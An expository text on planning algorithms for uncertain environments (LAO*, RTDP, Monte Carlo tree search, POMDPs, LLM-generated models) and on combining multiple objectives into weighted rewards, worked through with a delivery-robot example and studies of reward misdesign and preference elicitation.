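The algorithm LAO\* starts with a model that contains only Start. It expands Start by adding the actions available there and the states they lead to, the Junction and the Yard, with their estimates. It then updates Start with the Bellman equation. The direct route comes to 3.5 + 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 7.25 = 7.95, the detour to 8.75 and the service door to 11. The direct route looks best, so LAO\* next expands the Junction, which leads to Goal. Further updates raise the estimate at Start to 8.09 and then towards 8.125. The search stops when the current policy leads only to expanded states and the estimates have settled. LAO\*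 never expands the Yard, because going that way costs at least 11 whatever the campus is like.

The argument fails if the estimate is too high. Suppose a shuttle carries robots from the Yard to Goal in 3 minutes, so the route through the service door takes 5. If the estimate for the Yard were 9, the search would still choose the direct route without expanding the Yard, so it would miss the shuttle.

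*Real-time dynamic programming* (RTDP) explores by simulated runs. Each run starts at Start. At each state, the program updates that state's estimate, takes the action that now looks best, and draws a random result, continuing until it reaches Goal. RTDP therefore concentrates its updates on states the current policy visits often and makes none to states the policy does not reach. In their lecture notes *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger state a theorem that RTDP with an admissible estimate converges to an optimal solution without necessarily computing estimates for all states. They also list as defects that RTDP keeps updating states whose estimates have already converged and that it has no rule for stopping.

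Labelled RTDP (Bonet and Geffner, 2003) fixes both. After a run, the program checks whether another update would noticeably change the estimate of a state, or of any state the current policy can reach from it. If not, it labels the state as solved, and later runs stop there. In the robot's case, the program labels the Junction after the first run that reaches it, and the search ends when it labels Start too.

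Both algorithms still recompute the cost of the service door each time they update Start, although it has no chance of being chosen. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm avoids this by starting with no actions and adding one only when the current estimates suggest it would lower the cost. In the second linear programme of the previous section, where each action is a condition on V(s), this means adding only the conditions that the current solution violates. The algorithm often considers 40 percent of the actions that iLAO\*, a faster variant of LAO\*, considers. On average, it solves problems 2.8 times as fast as iLAO\* and 3.7 times as fast as labelled RTDP.

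This kind of search also works with limits on secondary costs. The method in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, while the best earlier methods solved 808.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Heuristic search becomes impractical when even the states a good policy could reach are too numerous. If each of 10 actions has 4 possible results, there are about 100 million ways for the next five steps to go. Monte Carlo tree search samples some of these futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It needs only a simulator that can draw a random result for an action, so nobody has to write out the probabilities. Each simulated run has four stages:

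1. *Selection.* Starting from the present state, the program moves down the tree of situations it has already recorded, choosing an action at each one and drawing a random result.
2. *Expansion.* When it arrives at a situation that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. *Simulation.* From there it plays on with some quick rule, often random choice, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. *Backup.* It goes back up the path and includes the cost of the run in the average for every action taken along the way.

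The difficult part is selection. An action with a poor average after three runs may simply have been unlucky, but runs spent on bad actions are wasted. The most common rule is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. For costs, it chooses the action that minimises

Q(s, a) − c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q(s, a) is the average cost so far of the runs that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of runs through s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that took a. The constant c sets how much the program explores. If the problem uses rewards instead of costs, the program maximises and the minus becomes a plus. The program first tries every action once, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

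Suppose that 20 runs have gone through Start. Sixteen took the direct route at an average cost of 8.2, and four took the detour at an average of 8.8. With c = 2, the direct route scores 8.2 − 0.87 = 7.33 and the detour scores 8.8 − 1.73 = 7.07, so the next run takes the detour. If the detour's average stays at 8.8, the program switches back to the direct route after two more runs. The logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so the program never stops trying any action permanently.

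When time runs out, the robot takes the action with the best average. The averages converge to the true values as the number of runs grows, but the program can't determine how far off they are at any given moment. Long tasks are especially hard because random play may never reach the goal. In the experiments of *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), UCT failed on long tasks that the paper's own planners solved. PROST, a planner built on UCT, has several remedies. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, it limits the search depth, ignores actions that can have no influence in the current state, and takes its first estimates from a simplified version of the problem without chance.

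### Planning again after every step

A planner that computes only the next action has to run again after the robot takes that action and sees where it has ended up. Each plan starts from the robot's current position and can look just a few steps ahead, and the planner never has to prepare for outcomes that do not occur.

An extreme version removes all chance from the model. FF-Replan, which won the 2004 competition, gave this kind of simplified problem to a fast classical planner and planned again whenever an outcome differed from the plan. This works for the delivery robot. Going direct has a cost of 7.25 in the simplified model, so the robot tries it. After a failure it makes the same plan again, so it behaves exactly as it would under the best policy.

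This approach does badly at the automatic door from the previous section, because the door rarely opens but the simplified model assumes it will open at the first check. The robot waits, finds the door shut and decides to wait again, which on average takes twice as long as going round. Replanning does not help because every new plan makes the same mistake. The approach does even worse when bad luck can be irreversible, because a planner that assumes good luck has no reason to avoid a staircase. Gimelfarb and colleagues report that Little and Thiébaux described a class of such "probabilistically interesting" problems in 2007, and that this work influenced later competitions.

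### When the state is hidden

So far the robot has always known its state. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, it receives only observations that depend on the state. It keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every step. If the robot took action a and observed o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over s,

where Z is the probability of the observation and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

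Suppose the failures on the direct route are caused by a door that is locked on one day in ten. Every try fails on those days, and on other days each try succeeds with probability 8/9. The first try then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, as in the original model. But the robot now learns from each failure: the probability that the door is locked rises from 10 percent to 50 percent after one failed try, and to 90 percent after two.

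The robot's best plan is now to go direct once and, if that fails, take the detour, at an expected cost of 8.25. The first try is still worthwhile, but a second would succeed with probability only 4/9. Success would save 5 minutes, the difference between being at the Junction and still having to take the detour, so the expected saving is 2.2 minutes, less than the try's cost of 3.5. If the door is locked, the policy that was best in the original model would have the robot keep trying it all day.

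An action can also be worth taking only for the information it provides. In the standard textbook example, used in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 percent of the time. If two results agree, the probability that they are right rises to 97 percent, so it can be worth listening again before opening a door.

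The planner can treat the belief as the state of a new MDP, but this MDP has infinitely many states, because probabilities vary continuously. With 30 hidden yes-or-no facts, a single belief is a list of about a billion probabilities. Programs therefore often represent a belief by a sample of possible states, called particles, and discard or reweight those that do not fit the observations. Curtis and colleagues distinguish *offline* solvers, which compute a policy for all beliefs, from *online* solvers, which plan from the current belief and replan after each observation. Offline solvers have trouble with large problems. POMCP, a widely used online solver, uses Monte Carlo tree search and starts each run from a state drawn from the belief.

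### What the robot gets from each method

| Method | What it returns | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value iteration, policy iteration | an action for every state | an optimal policy, or one within a known error if the planner computes bounds |
| LAO\*, labelled RTDP | an action for every state the policy can reach from Start | an optimal policy if the estimate is admissible and the stopping threshold small enough |
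| Monte Carlo tree search | the next action | the right choice in the limit of infinitely many runs |
| Replanning without chance | a list of steps, usually good for one or a few | none in general |
| Online POMDP solvers | the next action for the current belief | depends on the solver, often only in the limit |

The policy from LAO\* contains no instruction for the Yard, so the robot has to plan again if somebody carries it there. The last three methods never produce a complete policy that could be stored or that a person could inspect.

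### Results from the competitions

Methods that plan as they go have done well in the International Planning Competition. In 2011, according to the *IPPC 2011 Presentation* (2011), PROST won the track for fully visible states with a score of 0.874. Glutton, a planner based on labelled RTDP, scored 0.795. A score of 0 means no better than acting at random or doing nothing, and 1 means matching the best entrant on every problem. The scores therefore compare the planners with each other and don't measure how far any of them was from optimal, which is unknown for most of these problems. In the track with hidden states, the winner scored 0.590. PROST won again in 2014.

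The 2023 contest moved to problems with continuous quantities, such as heating a building or flying drones. Twenty-nine teams registered, but only one submitted a final planner that the organisers could score. That planner, DiSProD, approximates how probabilities spread over future steps and improves its actions by following the gradient of the expected reward. It had the best or joint-best result on 18 of the 40 problems. Two versions of the organisers' baseline did so on 15 and 10, although neither replanned during execution. One set of problems, about recommending items to users, had up to 40,000 possible actions per step. Gimelfarb and colleagues left this set out of their later comparison because no method had done significantly better on it than choosing actions at random.

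### Models written by language models

All these methods require someone to write the model in an unfamiliar notation, which takes skill. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for this work. Given a plain-English description and some worked examples, the language model writes the starting state, actions and rewards as logical rules. A conventional program then works out every reachable state and writes a PRISM model, from which the model checker Storm computes the policy.

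The 15 test scenarios involved stacking blocks, driving a factory vehicle and carrying balls between rooms. According to the results table, GPT-4o wrote correct rules for 13, though the text mentions a small error in one more. GPT-5-mini got all 15 right, and much stronger models have come out since. GPT-4o's errors were mostly wrong names, such as "ball3" where the rules needed "ball3_position", and an expert could correct them quickly. The method does not solve the problem of size, because the program still lists every reachable state, and the largest planning model had only 2,027 states. Experts also had to supply the probabilities, because the language model could not work them out.

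Curtis and colleagues get the probabilities partly from data. Their system starts with ten demonstrations by a person, and a language model writes short programs for how the world changes, what the robot observes and what it gains. The system then looks for recorded events that would be impossible under the programs and prompts the language model to fix them. In seven simulated problems with hidden states, planning with these programs matched or beat every alternative tested, including prompting the language model for each action, which often got stuck in loops. The check only tests whether the programs allow the recorded events, so a program that allows almost anything also passes. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the distributions were too broad and made the robot less efficient.

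For problems without chance, language models can replace more of the planner. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs that act as policies for a whole family of problems. The programs solved more competition problems than conventional planners did within the same limits on time and memory. Replacing meaningful words with arbitrary symbols sometimes even improved the results, which is evidence that the models were not just remembering solutions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes the broader comparison in its title.

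Translating people's requests into a formal model is a separate difficulty. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, most of them by people who had never used PDDL. Half of the goals cannot be expressed in PDDL, so a good translator has to recognise when to refuse. Feedback from a planner can catch some errors, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it substantially raised the share of usable models across thirteen kinds of problem. But a planner can only detect a model that is malformed or has no solution. If a language model gave the direct route a success rate of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.8, PRISM would accept the file and return the best policy for a model that does not match the building.

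## How do several objectives become one score, and who sets the weights?

The usual method is a weighted sum. Each objective gets a weight, and the planner multiplies a policy's expected total on each objective by its weight and adds the results:

U(π) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The delivery robot therefore needs only one number, w, which is how many minutes count as much as one collision. A policy's score is its minutes plus w times its collisions, and lower scores are better.

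### One cost for each action

Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, state the fact that makes weighted sums convenient:

E[w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ] = w₁E[r₁] + … + wₙE[rₙ]

This is why weighting before or after averaging gives the same result, even if slow runs also tend to have more collisions. A run's total is a sum over steps, so the planner can apply the weights to each action before planning starts. One try at the direct route adds 2 + 0.1w to the weighted total, the detour adds 5, fast adds 1 + 0.2w and slow adds 3 + 0.05w. The states and probabilities stay the same, so the result is an ordinary MDP that value iteration and the other standard methods can solve unchanged.

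Leaving w unspecified lets us see which policy suits which owner. Going slow at the Junction takes 13.3 minutes per collision avoided, and taking the detour at Start takes 20. Going slow is therefore worthwhile only when w is above 13.3, and the detour only when w is above 20.

| One collision counts as | Best policy | Minutes | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| less than 13.3 minutes | direct-fast | 3.5 | 0.325 |
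| 13.3 to 20 minutes | direct-slow | 5.5 | 0.175 |
| more than 20 minutes | detour-slow | 8 | 0.05 |

Detour-fast, the dominated policy, would need a w that is both above 20 and below 13.3.

The owner doesn't need a precise weight, since 14 and 19 give the same plan. But the plan changes in jumps. Raising w from 5 to 13 has no effect, and raising it from 13 to 14 cuts collisions by almost half. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that an engineer who wants twice the output from a power station can't get it simply by doubling the reward for output. A large problem may have many switching points, and the person choosing the weights usually doesn't know where they are.

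### Units and scales

People often write weights as fractions that add up to 1, which makes them look like shares of importance, but weights mean little without the units of the objectives. Suppose the owner says time and collisions matter equally and gives each a weight of 0.5. If the model measures time in minutes, one collision counts as much as one minute, and the robot goes direct-fast. If it measures time in hours, one collision counts as much as one hour, and the robot goes detour-slow.

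A common remedy is to normalise, rescaling each objective so that its worst value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. The robot's four policies range over 4.5 minutes and 0.275 collisions. Equal weights on the rescaled values therefore trade 4.5 minutes for 0.275 collisions, an exchange rate of 16.4 minutes per collision, and direct-slow is best. The result no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on the range of the available options. Suppose the owner could also have a person escort the robot, which takes 12.5 minutes and never leads to a collision. The ranges grow to 9 minutes and 0.325 collisions, the exchange rate rises to 27.7, and detour-slow becomes the best policy. Adding the escort changes the plan even though the escort is not the best option at either rate.

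It is safer to state the exchange rate directly, as in "one collision is as bad as 15 minutes". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest going further and expressing every objective in money, so that the planner can add them without weights. They found that more effects of driving already have a price than they had expected. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Other effects are harder to price, such as breaking traffic law, which can lead to fines, lost time and prison, with no obvious conversion between them.

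### When adding is justified

The textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, gives the standard condition for adding objectives together, called *additive independence*. A person's utility can be written as a sum with one term per objective exactly when the person cares only about the probabilities for each objective separately, and not about which results occur together.

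Two coin tosses can test this condition. With the first coin, heads means a 3-minute delivery without a collision, and tails means a 7-minute delivery with one. With the second, heads means 3 minutes with a collision, and tails means 7 minutes without. Both coins give a 50 percent chance of a slow delivery and a 50 percent chance of a collision, so an owner who meets the condition must be indifferent between them. But suppose customers accept a parcel that is late or dented, and demand a refund only when it is both. The owner then prefers the second coin, and no sum of a time term and a collision term can express that preference.

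A weighted sum requires more than additive independence. Each term must also be linear, so the tenth minute must change the score by as much as the first. A delivery deadline breaks this rule. Knox and colleagues give an example from self-driving taxis, where a natural measure of progress is the share of the route completed. One taxi always drops its passenger halfway. Another completes half of its trips and cancels the other half before setting off. Average progress is 50 percent for both, though most commuters would much rather have the second taxi. Planners can handle preferences like these with other methods or a larger model.

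### Trial and error

In practice, designers mostly set weights by trial and error. They write a reward function, look at what the resulting policy does, change the numbers and repeat. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and eight research teams told them how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams had defined a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the objectives by hand until the car drove acceptably.

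Knox and colleagues then tested the published reward functions on a choice with an obvious answer, between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score. This can happen if, for example, a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a collision subtracts 10. A crash halfway then earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, and the parked car earns none.

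The remaining two failed a stricter test, which asks how often a car may crash before it would be better to leave it parked. At the break-even point,

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed. Suppose a collision costs 150 points in the invented example. A crash halfway then totals −100, a success 100 and staying parked 0, so p is 0.5. This reward approves of any car that crashes on fewer than half its trips. Requiring 999 successes for each crash would take a penalty of almost 100,000 points. By the estimates of Knox and colleagues, none of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American of 16 or 17. The strictest one would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards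 don't apply.)

One argument for low penalties is that a learning program penalized heavily for its early crashes may settle on standing still and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The argument hardly applies to a planner, which doesn't learn by crashing.

Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This practice, known as reward shaping, can change which policy is best. One of these reward functions penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

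Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that reward design by trial and error was also common outside driving. Of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92 percent had used it for their most recent reward function. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts had to assign rewards to only four situations, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, but 53 percent of them wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

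The main reason was that experts scored how good each situation looked, whereas the algorithm adds up the scores over time. An expert might give half a point for being hungry but not thirsty, since drinking is progress towards eating. But an agent that stays beside the water collects that half point on nearly every step, which can add up to more than it would earn by walking to the food.

68 percent of the experts had also fitted their reward to one learning algorithm or its settings, so it gave worse results with others. An exact planner does not have this problem, since it finds the best policy for any reward. But it will still return the wrong policy if that policy scores highest under the reward.

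*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a check that designers can run on a reward function before training. An expert watches pairs of recorded runs and picks the better run in each pair. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the reward function agrees with the expert. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so 12 agreements and 3 disagreements give 0.6. In a study with 11 people, participants who had the coefficient were more likely to choose a reward function that improved the policy, and they reported less mental effort.

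That study only asked people to choose between finished reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights themselves for a simulated moon lander. All could see the total reward their weights gave to each recorded run, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of tests, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Everyone had to match the preferences of one expert, who was also one of the researchers.

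Tuning was still laborious, since participants with the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models directly on the expert's comparisons, using a smooth version of the coefficient. These models matched or beat those trained the usual way on three standard simulated tasks, and they captured different driving styles better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

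### Asking people for weights

The *analytic hierarchy process* gets weights from questions in words. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply it to a robot with three objectives. The user compares them two at a time on a scale from 1 ("equally preferred") to 9 ("extremely preferred"). In their example, the user very strongly prefers safety to speed, which is a 7, extremely prefers safety to energy saving, which is a 9, and is indifferent between speed and energy:

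| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Speed | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix A, meaning the vector w that satisfies Aw = λw for the largest possible number λ. With three objectives, we can get the same weights by taking the cube root of the product of each row and dividing each root by the sum of all three. The cube roots here are 3.98, 0.52 and 0.48, so the weights are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

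The method also checks whether the answers are consistent. If speed and energy are equally important and safety scores 7 against speed, safety should also score 7 against energy, but the user gave it 9. If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of objectives, 3, but here it is 3.007. The inconsistency index is (3.007 − 3)/2, or 0.0035, which is 0.6 percent of the average index for random answers. Thomas Saaty, who invented the method, accepted anything up to 10 percent.

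Consistent answers can still lead to a bad plan, because the question "how strongly do you prefer safety to speed?" includes no amounts. Suppose the delivery robot's owner answers "very strongly", a 7. If the planner applies the 7 to collisions and minutes, a collision counts as 7 minutes and the robot goes direct-fast, the policy with the most collisions. If it applies the 7 to the normalised values of the original four policies, a collision counts as 115 minutes and the robot goes detour-slow. The formula in the 2021 paper multiplies the weights by the raw numbers of collisions, time steps and watt-hours. In a longer article, *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions*, Wohlrab and Garlan (2022) first convert each quantity into a utility. They note that an S-shaped curve often suits this, with one range of values that is good enough and another that is insufficient. Somebody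 then has to choose the curves, and the planner can no longer simply add up costs step by step.

The 2022 article describes a tool for several people who disagree. Each person moves sliders to compare the objectives and can add hard limits with reasons. The tool then computes Kendall's coefficient of concordance,

W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n)),

where k people rank n objectives and S is the sum of the squared differences between each objective's total of ranks and the average total. If three people rank three objectives identically, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so S is 18 and W is 1. If each objective comes first once, second once and third once, all the totals are 6 and W is 0. Below 0.3, the tool suggests specific changes, such as the end user lowering one slider a little or persuading the safety expert to lower another. It also finds limits that can't both hold, such as a speed of at least 2 metres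 per second for the end user and at most 1 for the safety expert. The final weights are an average of everyone's weights, and the average can give some people more influence. Wohlrab and Garlan acknowledge that people may exaggerate to offset the others.

Fourteen academics tried the tool, with a researcher playing the other parties in the chat. They found it hard to see whether several people's preferences agreed, and they liked the suggestions. Forty percent said the tool was not easy to use, though 92 percent thought it could be useful in real applications. The number of comparisons grows from 3 for three objectives to 45 for ten. One participant wanted to run the system, see how it behaved and then adjust the weights. The tool doesn't support this, because it shows people each other's priorities but not the plan those priorities would produce. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation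 for Automated Decision Making*, asks which changes in the utility function would lead to a different policy. For the delivery robot, those are the changes that cross either of the two switching points.

### Comparing results instead of objectives

People can also choose between results without thinking about weights. If the robot's owner prefers direct-slow to direct-fast, a collision must count for more than 13.3 minutes. If the owner also prefers direct-slow to detour-slow, a collision must count for less than 20 minutes. These two answers settle the plan if a weighted sum fits the owner's preferences.

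In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) drop that condition and assume only that more of each desirable thing is better. Their program models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives a best guess and margin of uncertainty for every possible result. After each answer, it updates the model and shows the option with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. The user either compares the new option with the current favourite, ranks it among all the options seen so far, or sorts the options into groups.

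With simulated users, ranking worked better than comparing pairs. Fifty people then tried the three methods on job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days of working from home. They answered on behalf of a person described to them, so Zintgraf and colleagues knew the correct utilities. In one minute, people answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of the other kinds. All three methods led to similarly good jobs. Most people liked ranking best, although it took slightly more effort.

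In a real case provided by the city of Amsterdam, simulations of a busy traffic area had produced results for 256 traffic-light settings on 11 objectives, and 75 of the settings were undominated. Two of the city's experts used the program to choose one, taking between two and six minutes each time. They chose the same setting by ranking but different settings by pairwise comparison. Both preferred ranking, but two people are too few to show that it is more reliable.

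### Planning with a range of weights

Asking a person about their priorities in different ways can produce different weights, so Chen, Boggess and colleagues let each weight be an interval. Their program finds the best policies at the extremes of the permitted weights and records the highest and lowest value of each objective among them. It then returns a *multi-strategy*, which may allow several actions in a state. The program looks for the multi-strategy that rules out the fewest actions while keeping every policy that follows it within those bounds. If a fire blocks one permitted road, a rescue robot can take another. The program handled a model with 113,901 states in under a minute but ran out of time on another with 12,475.

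If the delivery robot's owner considers a collision as bad as 10 to 18 minutes of travel, the best policies are direct-fast and direct-slow, so the multi-strategy permits only the direct route, at either speed. If the range is 10 to 25 minutes, the extremes are direct-fast and detour-slow, which give bounds of 3.5 to 8 minutes and 0.05 to 0.325 collisions. All four policies fall within these bounds, so the multi-strategy permits every action. This includes the combination of detour and fast, which is dominated, because keeping each objective within bounds does not rule out dominated policies.

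Chen, Boggess and colleagues tested the approach with 100 people online. To state their preferences about distance, risk and parcels collected, each person typed in weights, rated the objectives, compared the objectives by name, and compared routes. The program combined the answers into intervals. When people saw a plan based on their own answers next to an arbitrary plan that did not fit those answers, they chose their own 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so either the weights captured their preferences only roughly or people had trouble judging the routes. In 71 percent of responses, people rated the multi-strategy more informative than a single plan, but they showed no significant preference for it overall.

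### Should engineers choose at all?

Hayes and colleagues object to tuning a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable, because the person tuning it sees only the policies for the rewards they try and may miss a much better one. Their example is a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One study used a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several utility functions and found better policies.

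They also question who should set the weights. An engineer who sets them for a dam is guessing what the government wants and how the weights will affect the water. For important decisions, they write, this is "not a responsibility that can be left to AI engineers". They would rather compute the policies that could be best for someone and let the people in charge choose among them.

They add that a single number explains little. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A program that stores only a total can report that swerving would have scored 3.451 points worse. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percent. The owner might reply that the estimate is too high, or that a bump would hardly bother the dog. Preferences also change over time, so a policy for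 one set of weights may become outdated. *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* (Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser, 2022) notes that designers usually fix both weights and limits in advance, and proposes a partly automatic way to adjust them during operation.

*Reward Is Enough* (2021) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton hold that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives and even an attitude to risk. A theorem from the 1940s supports them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a single number. The robot's owner must eventually pick one policy, however many things the owner cares about.

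The theorem assigns a number to each complete run, while an MDP needs a reward for each step. Adding information to the state often solves this. If customers want refunds only for parcels that are both late and dented, the state can record the time elapsed and any dents, and the planner can subtract the cost of the refund on arrival. But if the owner wants two neighbourhoods to have equal numbers of collisions on average, no score for single runs can express that preference, because it concerns the average over all runs. Such an owner violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and part of the dispute is whether the fault lies with the owner or the condition.

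The complaint about explanations is weaker for planners than for programs that learn only a total, because a planner can report its policy's minutes and collisions separately if the designers kept the separate figures. The point about authority is harder to answer. By the theorem, a single number can represent a consistent person's preferences, but the person may not know that number before seeing the options, and an engineer is even less likely to know it.

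Even when a planner computes many policies, engineers still influence the decision by choosing which objectives to model and how to measure them. Somebody must also pick a policy at the end, and Knox and colleagues note that most of their checks apply to that choice too. The robot's owner can choose from a table with three rows, but the experts in Amsterdam still had 75 settings to choose from after removing the dominated ones.

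## What can be computed when the weights are not settled?

Suppose the robot's owner cannot say how many extra minutes would be as bad as one collision. The planner can compute a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weight, and a person can choose among them. Alternatively, the owner can replace the weight with a limit, such as an average of 0.25 collisions per delivery, and ask for the quickest policy that stays within it.

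Roijers and colleagues describe two situations that call for a set of policies. In the first, the weights exist but keep changing. Their example is a public transport operator that trades commuters' time against pollution and pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Replanning the whole network every day may take too long, but the operator can compute a set of plans once and look up the best one for each day's price. In the second, nobody can state the weights. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient, who would find it very hard to say in advance how many side effects a better chance of a cure is worth, but easier to choose between actual treatments.

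### The Pareto front and the convex coverage set

The *Pareto front* contains every policy that no other policy dominates. The *convex coverage set* contains a best policy for every possible choice of weights. For the robot's four fixed policies the two sets are the same, and leave out only detour-fast. They would differ if the robot could also cross the Junction at medium speed, taking 2 minutes with 0.14 expected collisions:

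```
collisions
0.325 |    ● direct-fast
0.300 |
0.275 |            ○ direct-medium
0.250 |
0.225 |
0.200 |                        × detour-fast
0.175 |                    ● direct-slow
0.150 |                                ○ detour-medium
0.125 |
0.100 |
0.075 |
0.050 |                                        ● detour-slow
      +--------+-------+-------+-------+-------+----
               4       5       6       7       8   minutes
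```

Policies further down and to the left are better. The filled circles form the convex coverage set, and all the circles together form the Pareto front. (The sketch rounds collisions to the nearest line.)

No weighted sum selects medium speed. Fast beats it if a collision counts as less than 16.7 minutes, slow beats it if a collision counts as more than 11.1 minutes, and every weight meets at least one of these conditions. An owner could still want direct-medium, for example because deliveries must average less than five minutes and direct-fast has too many collisions.

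That owner can do even better by letting the robot toss a coin at the Junction. Going fast half the time and slow half the time takes 2 minutes on average, like medium speed, but with only 0.125 collisions. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, if random choices are acceptable, mixing policies from the convex coverage set gives results at least as good as those of any other policy. The planner needs the full Pareto front only if random choices are ruled out and the owner's preferences may not fit a weighted sum. This assumes that the owner judges policies by their averages. The mixture has to combine neighbours on the curve. A coin toss between direct-fast and detour-slow averages 5.75 minutes and 0.1875 collisions, which is worse than direct-slow on both counts.

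### Convex hull value iteration

One way to compute the convex coverage set is to run value iteration for all weights at once. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, stores a set of vectors for each state instead of a single number. In each round, the program combines each action's cost with every choice of vectors from the next states. It then discards the vectors not needed for any weight.

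For the robot, the program starts with (0, 0) everywhere. After one round, the Junction has the vectors (1, 0.2) for fast and (3, 0.05) for slow, and these never change. Start has (2, 0.1) for direct and (5, 0) for the detour. In round 2, the direct route can lead to the Junction, which has two vectors, or back to Start, which also has two, so it produces four combinations. One of them is

(2, 0.1) + 0.8 × (1, 0.2) + 0.2 × (2, 0.1) = (3.2, 0.28).

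The detour adds two more, (6, 0.2) and (8, 0.05), and the program keeps three of the six:

| Round | Vectors produced at Start | Vectors kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | (2, 0.1), (5, 0) |
| 2 | 6 | (3.2, 0.28), (4.8, 0.16), (8, 0.05) |
| 3 | 8 | (3.44, 0.316), (5.36, 0.172), (8, 0.05) |
| 4 | 8 | (3.488, 0.3232), (5.472, 0.1744), (8, 0.05) |

The vectors approach the values of direct-fast, direct-slow and detour-slow. From round 2 onward the program also produces (6, 0.2), the vector of detour-fast, and discards it each time. Whiteson and Roijers (2016), in *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, identify this as the method's main computational burden. The method produces many surplus vectors, and to check whether it can drop one, it must solve a small linear programme that looks for a weight at which that vector is best.

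### Solving one weighted problem after another

The alternative is to call the unchanged ordinary planner repeatedly with different weights. There are infinitely many weights, so the difficulty is knowing which to try and when to stop. *Optimistic linear support* solves this by trying only the weights at which two known policies tie.

For the robot, the planner first solves the two extremes, returning direct-fast when only time matters and detour-slow when only collisions matter. These policies tie at a total of 8.82 when a collision counts as 4.5 / 0.275 = 16.4 minutes. At that weight, the planner finds direct-slow, which has a lower total of 8.36. Direct-slow ties with direct-fast at 13.3 minutes and with detour-slow at 20. The planner finds nothing better at either weight, so the set is complete after five runs.

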